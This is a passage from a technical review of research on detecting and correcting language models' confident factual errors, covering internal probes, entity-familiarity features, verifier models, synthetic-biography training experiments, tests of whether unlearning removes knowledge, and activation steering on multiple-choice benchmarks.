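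Associated errors come closer to what the hypothesis requires, because the model's confidence in them is as high as in its correct answers. But the last-token probe still scored 0.69, so these errors are at least partly detectable. Cheang and colleagues' selection method may also have made them harder to detect, because every associated error relies on the name more than the average correct answer does. A probe that measures this reliance would tend to rate them as correct.

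The AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in a test, because a detector's score is the average of its scores on the two kinds of error, weighted by their shares. A detector that scored 0.69 on one kind and 0.93 on the other would score about 0.89 on Llama's mix, but only 0.81 if half of the errors were associated. The second figure is close to the scores on the CyberMetric exam, although nobody has measured the share of associated errors there.

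Cheang and colleagues found the same difficulty when they trained the model itself. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also wrongly refused 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, about the same rate as for associated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated errors.

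*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial counterpoint using a different method. It compared activity in groups of internal features that it labels by function, such as fact retrieval and entity recall. On open questions from Natural Questions, retrieval activity persisted in wrong answers, but two of the retrieval groups were less strongly coupled than in truthful answers. If this also held for associated errors, a probe that measured coordination between parts of the model might detect some of them. But the comparison pools all wrong answers, so the difference could come mostly from unassociated ones.

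### Why plausible options may favour associated errors

Multiple-choice tests may produce more associated errors than open questions. This is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues used only sentence completions without answer options.

Two of the wrong options, The Smiths and The Stone Roses, are Manchester bands, so a model trained on text about the city's music has probably learned to associate both with the words in the Boardwalk question. Without answer options, a model with little relevant knowledge might spread its probability over many names, which would reveal its uncertainty. The four options remove most of those names and keep the ones with real associations, which could leave one wrong band with a clear lead.

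*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar error on an open-ended question from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The paper attributes the error to the strong link between "computer scientist" and the Association. Someone writing a multiple-choice version of the question would probably use the Association as a wrong option.

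The example also shows a gap in the labelling method. The misleading association comes from the description "computer scientist", not the person's name, so researchers who blocked attention only from the name might classify this error as unassociated.

The inference applies only when the model has learned something about a question's subject. Otherwise, no option can benefit from a link to the subject, and the model may choose by letter. To test the inference, researchers could ask the same questions with and without options and apply the blocking method to both sets of errors. With options, they would also have to block attention from the subject to the options, since the model could combine the two before information reaches the last token.

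### Why a familiar name is not a verified answer

Unassociated errors are easy to detect partly because models represent whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found internal features that represent this familiarity in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient shows how active it is. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

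They measured each feature at the last token of the entity's name and scored it by the fraction of known entities on which it was active minus the fraction of unknown ones. Some features separated the two groups well for all four types of entity, most clearly in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown entities were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

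These features affect whether the model refuses to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the 2B model, it refused nearly every question, including one about where LeBron James was born. Raising the "known" feature made the model slightly less likely to refuse, and in one example it invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

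The features also affect recall directly. In the later layers, certain attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) extract facts from the tokens of a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, and raising the "known" feature increased it.

Familiarity cannot verify an answer, because the model computes it at the name, before giving any answer, so the signal is the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A model may recognise the Boardwalk and have learned several facts about it without having learned who first played there. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known if the model got two of its attributes right, though it may have got others wrong. Familiarity can separate obscure subjects from well-known ones but offers little help with associated errors, which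 mostly concern well-known people.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors more directly. They read the hidden state between the question and the answer, and excluded questions the model refused to answer. In Gemma 2B, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent that something is unknown or undisclosed, which makes it a confidence signal too.

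They caution that a model that can recognise entities may still lack other kinds of self-knowledge. When they asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know.

### Evidence from the question and evidence from the answer

A probe that reads a finished answer has more information available. It can use how the question and answer fit together, or the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using open questions from four datasets and 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

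They first trained ordinary error probes, then stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe read. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking attention to random words of the question had much less effect.

Two further tests supported the division. In the first, Luo and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question, which made the answer wrong. The probe's prediction changed more often in question-anchored cases. In the second, they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's predictions shifted substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones, so the evidence in the answer-anchored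 cases must have come from the answer.

Models were more accurate on question-anchored cases, which also concerned more popular entities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal from the question is stronger when the model has the relevant knowledge, and the signal from the answer is stronger when it doesn't.

Part of this pattern may come from how the question-anchored group is defined. If blocking the question usually makes a probe more likely to classify an answer as wrong, verdicts of "right" would change to "wrong", while verdicts of "wrong" would stay the same. The question-anchored group would then consist mainly of answers that the probe first classified as right, most of which are correct. Comparing the two groups separately for each original verdict would remove this effect.

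The distinction did help detection. A classifier could tell from the unblocked hidden state which kind of case it was, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 for the three models in the main comparison. Luo and colleagues used its output π to combine two specialised probes:

p = π · p_question + (1 − π) · p_answer.

For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from an ordinary probe's 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. Combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.891 and 0.712. A second method, which adjusted the attention from the answer to the question before the probe read the hidden state, reached 0.940 and 0.791.

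A question-anchored verdict can still be wrong. The blocking test shows that the probe used information from the question, but that information may be a false association between the question and the answer. The results are therefore compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, who found that information flows from the subject just as strongly in associated errors.

Multiple choice probably weakens the signal from the answer, since neither the chosen letter nor the text of the chosen option predicted errors much better than chance on CyberMetric. A probe there has to rely on information flowing from the question and the options, where associated errors look most like correct answers. Luo and colleagues did not test multiple choice, so this too is an inference.

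### Confidence and recall in the same parts of the model

A model might still catch an associated error if it computed its confidence separately from its answer, as in the second-order system that Kumaran and colleagues describe. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this separation in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

One study used a probe that reads the model's last layer at the end of the question and predicts how often the model will answer correctly. Its training target was the share of correct answers among the 32 the model gave to each question. The researchers then intervened in the model and compared the change in the model's accuracy with the change in the probe's prediction.

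In the first experiment they ran each question three times. The clean run was normal. In the corrupted run, they replaced the input vectors of the subject's name with zeros. In the restored run, they did the same but put back the clean hidden state at one location. Let m be the model's probability for the correct first token and p the probe's output. If the same locations matter equally for both, then

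(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

If restoring one location recovers half of the lost probability, it should also recover half of the probe's lost confidence. On 100 factual questions, this rule usually explained more than 60% of the variation in m across locations.

In the second experiment, they switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time (feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately) and tested on five question sets, including MMLU and the science test ARC. When removing a layer hurt accuracy, it also tended to shift the probe's prediction, more than chance would explain in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The relation was weaker than in the first experiment and explained a median of 33% of the variation.

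Teplica and colleagues conclude that models handle recall and uncertainty in largely the same parts of the network. A false association could then affect both, raising the probability of the wrong answer and the model's apparent confidence in it. But different computations can occur in the same layer, and methods that remove whole layers cannot separate them.

The study also provides little evidence about confident errors, which matter most here. The first experiment excluded questions for which the correct token had a probability of 5% or less, because there was almost no correct recall to trace. This removed the cases where the model was confidently wrong. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the probe may follow the route that leads to the wrong answer, as the rival explanation predicts, but they did not measure this.

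### From a chosen band to a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, the model must also turn its preferred band into a letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced this step in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

The first test, a task called Colors, measured whether the models could match an answer to its letter at all. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. The model needs no knowledge and only has to give the letter beside "yellow". Many models scored perfectly or nearly so on Colors but far lower on MMLU, so matching answers to letters was not their main problem. During its training, an Olmo base model went from near chance to almost perfect on Colors between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, while checkpoints from that period still did poorly on harder tests.

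To find where the choice forms, the researchers ran the same question twice with the options in different orders, so that the correct letter was A in the first run and B in the second. They then copied the hidden state at the prompt's last token, at one layer, from the second run into the first. If the output changed from A to B, that hidden state already contained the choice.

In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the hidden state had no effect before about layer 22 and a decisive effect at layer 24, mostly because of a single attention head in that layer. The letter became prominent only later, and its score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Attention heads again favoured one letter over the others, while the feed-forward layers raised the scores of all four letters together.

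When the answer options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo gave some probability to A, B, C and D in its earlier layers and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 its label.

This affects where to train a probe. At the last token of the prompt, Olmo's early layers do not yet hold the choice. The layers after 24 do, but they may hold little more than "the second option". Any evidence for or against each band may remain at the tokens of the options, with attention copying only the result to the last token. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not determine where the model compares the options, but training probes at the end of each option as well as at the last token would test this possibility.

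This is also a reason to be cautious about earlier results. Park and colleagues' answer probe read only the last token, so it could miss evidence that was present at the options but not carried forward to that token. Li and colleagues used a fixed depth of about 70%, which is about layer 22 in a 32-layer model. In Olmo, that would be just before the choice arrives, although they used other models and read at the letter itself. The decisive layers differ between models, so researchers need to find them for each one.

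The tracing covered only questions that the models answered correctly. If the models use the same mechanism when they choose wrong answers, a false association with The Stone Roses will produce the letter C as readily as a true association would have produced B.

### A wrong association, the right fact, or both

The rival explanation and missing knowledge can both apply to the same error. If blocking attention from the subject shows that an error is associated, the model has learned something that supports the wrong answer, but this doesn't establish whether it has also learned the right one. For example, a model that associates the Boardwalk with The Stone Roses may never have learned the link to Oasis, or it may have learned both links and followed the stronger one. These two cases lead to different expectations.

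| What the model has learned | Likely cause of the error | Error probe | Rewording or restoring context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Guessing | Can do well by detecting weak recall | Answers vary, or a default answer recurs |
| Only the wrong association | Recall of the association | Weak | The same wrong answer tends to recur |
| Both | The wrong association outweighs the fact | Weak, unless the conflict leaves a trace | May bring out the correct answer |
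| Only the right fact | The format, such as a preference for one letter | Depends on whether the fault leaves a trace | Often brings out the correct answer |

In the second row, both explanations are right. The model lacks the fact it would need to reject its answer, and the wrong association keeps it confident anyway. Supplying the fact might let the model check its answer. In the third row, the model has the fact but doesn't retrieve it or gives it too little weight. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, which shows that a model can know a fact and still be confidently wrong.

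*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a behavioural distinction that helps separate these rows. It calls an error a semantic illusion if an equivalent wording of the question corrects it, and a confabulation if it recurs under every equivalent wording. A correction through rewording shows that the model could access the knowledge without any change to its weights, which points to the third or fourth row. Recurrence is harder to interpret because it fits both the second row and a model that gives the same default answer whenever it doesn't know the fact.

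Blocking attention from the subject can help resolve that remaining ambiguity, since it should barely change a default answer but greatly change a recalled association. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether rewording the question would lead their models to the right answer for any of the associated errors. Running this test on Llama's 1,406 cases would show how many of its least detectable errors concern facts it had learned.

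## Experiments that add, remove or redirect knowledge

An error probe may do better on questions where the model has the relevant knowledge simply because those questions differ in other ways. For example, they tend to concern more famous subjects, and fame alone changes which kinds of error a model makes. Comparing sets of questions cannot fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of such differences. An experiment can come closer by changing the model's knowledge, or the information available to the detector, while keeping the question and answer the same.

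The ideal experiment would start with a model that has wrongly picked The Stone Roses for the Boardwalk question and an error probe that gives that answer a low risk score. Researchers would then supply the fact about Oasis, leave the wrong answer in place and measure the score again. If the score rises, the probe missed the error because the model lacked the fact. If it stays low even though the model can now state the fact, the probe has some other fault. Researchers would also supply an unrelated fact as a control, because any extra text or training might shift the score. None of the studies below runs exactly this experiment on multiple-choice questions, but each covers part of it.

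### Giving the detector a second model

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, changed the detector's input. They studied wrong answers that a model repeats. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and they called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 responses meant the same thing. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ, and the models answered them without answer options.

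Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.

A model can make a self-consistent error without being completely certain of its answer. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the model's probabilities for each token and rescales them, making the leading answer more likely. A model that assigns 80% probability to one single-token answer and 20% to another would produce the first in all 15 samples about 40% of the time.

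Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by building a dataset for each, with the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers in both. Their error probe was a small neural network that took the hidden state at the answer's last token as input. The table gives the probe's AUROC, with SciQ before the slash and TriviaQA after it.

| Model | Varying errors, own hidden states | Repeated errors, own hidden states | Repeated errors, with a second model |
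|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.925 / 0.927 | 0.792 / 0.792 | 0.866 / 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.889 / 0.947 | 0.825 / 0.863 | 0.840 / 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.858 / 0.957 | 0.747 / 0.851 | 0.812 / 0.933 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.865 / 0.906 | 0.773 / 0.816 | 0.855 / 0.850 |

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among samples, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition, because the researchers selected the repeated errors for their lack of disagreement. The probe doesn't use the samples, so its drop is more informative. Its score fell by 0.06 to 0.14 but stayed well above chance, so the hidden state contains some information about even repeated errors.

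The last column shows the effect of a second model, which the researchers call a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the verifier's hidden states. The final risk score is a weighted average,

score = (1 − λ) · s_own + λ · s_verifier,

with λ chosen on validation questions. The verifier was Qwen2.5 14B, except when that model had written the answers, in which case it was Llama 3.1 70B. The AUROC on repeated errors rose in all eight cases, by 0.015 to 0.082.

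The missing-knowledge hypothesis predicts such a gain on repeated errors if the verifier has facts that the first model lacks. But the verifier also helped with varying errors. Those gains were smaller in absolute terms because the scores were already closer to 1. On average, the verifier closed about 30% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on repeated errors and about 32% on varying ones, so its benefit was not specific to repeated errors.

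Tan and colleagues also tested verifiers of different sizes on repeated errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. Qwen2.5 7B's own hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's hidden states alone | Both models' hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The large verifiers did best, and with the 72B verifier, the best weight for the first model's own hidden states was zero. Greater knowledge would explain this, but large models may also represent an answer's plausibility more clearly.

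Knowledge is a less plausible explanation for the results of the two 3B verifiers, which probably hold fewer facts than the 7B model whose answers they check. They may hold a few facts that it lacks, or they may make errors on different questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. A second model that errs on different questions can improve error detection even if it has no more knowledge overall.

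The 3B verifiers also scored 0.813 on their own, almost as high as a probe on the 7B model's hidden states. Much of the information a probe uses, such as how hard the question looks or how well the answer fits it, may therefore be available to any model given the question and the answer.

Splitting the questions by whether the verifier can answer them itself would show more clearly whether the gain comes from knowledge. If the gain came only from questions the verifier answers correctly, its factual knowledge would be the likely cause. Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

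In the study of similar scientists, a checker that had both scientists' profiles detected Llama's errors far better than the probes did. This was not the ideal experiment, because the checker differed from the probes in more than its access to the facts.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce

Researchers rarely know which facts were in a model's training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on invented facts. Few experiments separate the storage of knowledge from access to it as clearly, though the work is old for this field.

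They generated 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the city where the employer is based. Each biography gave these facts in six sentences, always in the same order in the basic version. One described Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta Platforms. They trained a model on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies had been in the training data without any questions about them.

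With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding words. However, the standard 124-million-parameter model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, the only fact that always came straight after the person's name. A model more than five times as large that had seen every biography 1,350 times also failed.

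Varying the training text made the difference.

| Biographies of each person in training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and used a nearly linear probe to predict each fact at several positions in the text. In the models trained on one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for employers was about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. In the models trained on five shuffled versions per person, it was nearly perfect as soon as the person's name had appeared.

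The first group of models had apparently linked the employer to everything before it in the biography, as in "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question gives only the name, so it does not trigger this link. The second group had linked the employer to the name itself.

The fact in the first group is inaccessible, in the sense used here. An answer probe on the hidden state for the question would not detect it, and rewording the question would not help if it still gave only the name. A researcher who tried both might reasonably call the fact absent. But the model could complete the sentence in the original biography, so Calderon and colleagues' method of restoring the source text would have detected the fact.

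Commercial and open models train on text that repeats well-known facts in different words, so for those facts they resemble the last row of the table more than the first. Facts that appear in one or two documents are more at risk, and these are also the kind that demanding exams test. Even so, the basic experiment probably overstates the risk. When only some of the people had varied biographies, the models also became much better at answering questions about the others. Mixing questions about half of the people into the initial training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography.

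Limited storage space doesn't obviously explain why a model lacks a fact. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Each invented birth date is drawn from 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits, or the capacity of eight parameters. How much a model stores depends on how long it is trained and how much useless text surrounds the facts, so it may still fail to store a rare fact.

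This approach could test the missing-knowledge hypothesis almost directly. Researchers could train one model on five shuffled biographies for some people, one biography for others and none for the rest, then ask multiple-choice questions about everyone's employer. If an error probe needs accessible knowledge, it should do well on the first group and poorly on the other two. The model would make few errors on the first group, so the researchers would have to insert wrong answers to get enough, and the probe may respond differently to inserted answers than to the model's own.

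### Hiding a fact and recovering it

Unlearning research tries to make a trained model lose certain knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, without harming its other abilities. A model that stops answering questions about a fact may have lost the fact, or it may still hold it but be unable or unwilling to produce it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test that distinguishes these cases.

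Their definition of removal uses a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had been 1949 instead, and a model had learned that year and then gone through the same unlearning. If the resulting weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, they contain no information about the year. In symbols, U removes the information if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning procedure, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, which is zero when one quantity tells us nothing about the other.

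Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They choose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining cannot teach the model the tested facts, so if it answers questions about them correctly again, the information must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

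The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The test covered three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the facts to be forgotten and to keep doing well on other text. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the topic to be forgotten. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers.

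They measured success with a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. These facts included the years of historical events and the answers to MMLU questions.

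The recovery rate does not subtract lucky guesses, so it is somewhat too high. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4% after recovery. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 45.4 of 55 points recovered, or 83%. Most of the information was still in the weights under either calculation.

For invented birthdays learned in a short additional round of training, the rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a rate below 35% means that these two methods removed almost all of that knowledge. The test can therefore detect when knowledge has been removed, which makes the high recovery for older facts more convincing.

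Deeb and Roger also created a case where they knew the facts were present. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

Probes would have missed much of this. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, although clever prompts can still extract the knowledge. The weights can therefore still hold a fact even when the model gets a multiple-choice question about it wrong and a probe fails to find the answer in its hidden state. Park and colleagues found both failures on MMLU STEM, but these failures don't establish that the models lacked the facts.

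Failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were removed either. If a method hid each fact differently, for example in a different layer, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

The same procedure would also work on errors that a model makes naturally. Researchers could take 400 questions about unrelated facts that a model got wrong, train it on the correct answers to 320 of them and test it on the other 80. A score well above guessing would suggest that the model already had some of the facts. Repeating the experiment with invented facts would show how much of the gain comes from learning the format. A null result would be weaker evidence of missing knowledge here than after unlearning. Unlearning suppresses many facts by the same procedure, and retraining can reverse it, whereas natural errors may each have a different cause.

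Newer work still has to distinguish hiding knowledge from removing it. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates 13 unlearning methods, separates those that change the weights from those that intervene only while the model runs. It notes that the weight-based methods rely on a model's answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Methods that intervene while the model runs may suppress an output but leave the underlying representation intact.

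### Steering away from predicted errors

If a model has the right answer but does not use it, changing its hidden states might make it give that answer. Park and colleagues' edits did this on TruthfulQA but gained almost nothing on MMLU STEM. MERA, a method from Hedström and colleagues, bases its edits on an error probe, so it doesn't need to predict which option is correct.

The probe estimates the model's error as w·h, where h is a hidden state and the error is 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label. When the estimate is above a threshold α, MERA makes the smallest change to h that brings it down to α:

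v = (α − w·h) · w / ‖w‖².

When the estimate is at or below α, the hidden state stays as it is. The strength of the push therefore varies with the question, but at each layer the push is always in the direction of w.

Hedström and colleagues tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Two of the five test sets were subsets of MMLU, with high-school and professional questions. The other three covered spam detection, the sentiment of financial text and yes-or-no questions about headlines. When steering improves accuracy, their score is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that it closes.

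MERA has 24 results on the MMLU subsets, counting both ways of reading the models' answers. Nineteen are zero and two are −0.01. The other three are positive, with +0.33 for a Llama model on high-school questions and two scores of +0.10 for a Qwen model on professional questions. On spam detection, the gains reached +0.87.

Missing knowledge could explain this pattern, since MMLU requires the model to recall facts, while the other tasks provide most of the needed information in the prompt. The researchers suggested the number of labels as a possible cause, among others, but not missing knowledge. They also noted that a linear probe cannot capture nonlinear relations between activations and errors. Their tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because the sets with four labels were the same ones that required recall.

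The reported accuracies suggest that much of MERA's success on the two-label tasks may have a simpler cause, which is that steering corrects a preference for the wrong label. On the yes-or-no questions, the six models started between 33% and 64% when the researchers read the answer at the end of the prompt. After steering, all six were between 66% and 69%. About 67.5% of these questions have the answer "No", so a model that always said "No" would have done as well. On spam detection, steering raised one Qwen model from 11% to 89%. The model would have had roughly these scores if it had always given the rare label before steering and always given the common one afterward.

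Such a correction can raise accuracy on MMLU only a little. In the high-school subset, the correct answer is least often A (20.7% of questions) and most often D (30.7%), so even switching from always answering A to always answering D would add only 10 percentage points.

MERA would probably have rejected a gain of that size. Before it steers at all, it tries ten thresholds on a separate calibration set and requires the improvement in accuracy to exceed

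b = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N),

where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of calibration questions and δ the accepted risk of a false positive. With K = 10, N = 210 and δ = 0.01, b is 0.135. The method therefore leaves the model alone unless steering raises accuracy on the calibration questions by more than 13.5 points. A vector that really corrected one answer in twenty would appear in the results as zero.

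The models also did very poorly on the high-school questions. Before steering, four of the six scored below 25% when the answer was read at the end of the prompt. A model that simply lacked the knowledge should score near the guessing level, so a faulty format or a strong preference for one letter probably contributed. The Llama model with the gain of +0.33 rose from 19.5% to about 46%, far more than it could score by always choosing the same letter. A few steering directions cannot have taught it high-school subjects, so it probably had knowledge that it was not using. The gain appeared under only one of the two ways of reading its answers, and no other model showed a similar gain on that subset.

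### Steering on questions the model can answer

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tests steering more strictly, because it selects errors on questions the model can usually answer. The model answers each question ten times with written reasoning. If at least six answers are correct, the paper labels the wrong answers with long reasoning as "overthinking". A model guessing at random among four options would get six or more right only 2% of the time. A model with partial knowledge would reach six by luck more often, but on most of these questions the model evidently had the knowledge it needed.

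The paper found 223 wrong answers of this kind using 300 MMLU STEM questions. A probe trained on the same subjects detected them with 70.0% accuracy. Steering with a vector made specifically for these errors left the model's accuracy unchanged (0.0 points). A more general vector lowered it by 7.0 points, and steering at several layers lowered it by 6.7.

The main experiments tested 29 versions of linear steering on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,273 medical questions from MedQA. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions that the paper examined closely, but it introduced at least about as many errors as it corrected. The same procedure did work in a check on refusals, a behaviour that a single direction is known to control.

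The paper attributes the failure to overlap between directions. About 88% of the vector for overthinking errors coincides with a general direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, and steering along that general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the overthinking direction from the hidden state reduced it by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. The direction that reveals these errors thus seems to overlap with computation that the model needs for correct answers. A probe can still read the error signal from this mixture, but adding a fixed vector disturbs both the signal and the computation.

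More flexible methods did better on the same questions. A small neural network that learned how to adjust each hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points without changing the model. Part of this second gain is guaranteed by how the paper labels errors, because a majority vote always corrects an error labelled as overthinking.

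The error signal was useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. A probe trained to predict correctness reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the MedQA test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best simple uncertainty measure that needed only one run. Using this probe to withhold answers produced the gain mentioned earlier. The paper did not repeat that test on MMLU STEM.

### Why failed steering is weak evidence of absence

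Steering with a fixed vector makes the same change on every question, so it cannot supply both the fact about Oasis needed for the Boardwalk question and the fact about cell membranes that the next question may need. It can make a model more cautious or move it away from an answer letter it chooses too often, so it corrects errors only if many of them share a cause of that sort. Steering will therefore fail if the facts are absent, and also if they are present but the errors have many different causes.

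Steering a model away from error has another weakness on multiple-choice questions, because moving it off The Stone Roses still leaves three bands to choose from. The earlier experiments that pushed models towards "unknown" turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but corrected few wrong answers.

If steering fails to correct an error, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Suppose that steering never corrects an error when the fact is absent, and corrects only 3% of errors when the model has it. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, one failed attempt raises the probability of absence from 50% to about 51%. The 3% is illustrative, but the results on overthinking errors suggest that the true figure can be very low for fixed vectors, at least after subtracting the correct answers that steering makes wrong.

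A vector's failure to correct errors would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the facts if the same vector had first corrected errors on comparable questions that the model could answer in other ways. The overthinking errors on MMLU STEM are close to such a test, and the vector made for them produced no net gain. So the lack of improvement on the rest of MMLU STEM is no reason to think that the model lacks the facts.
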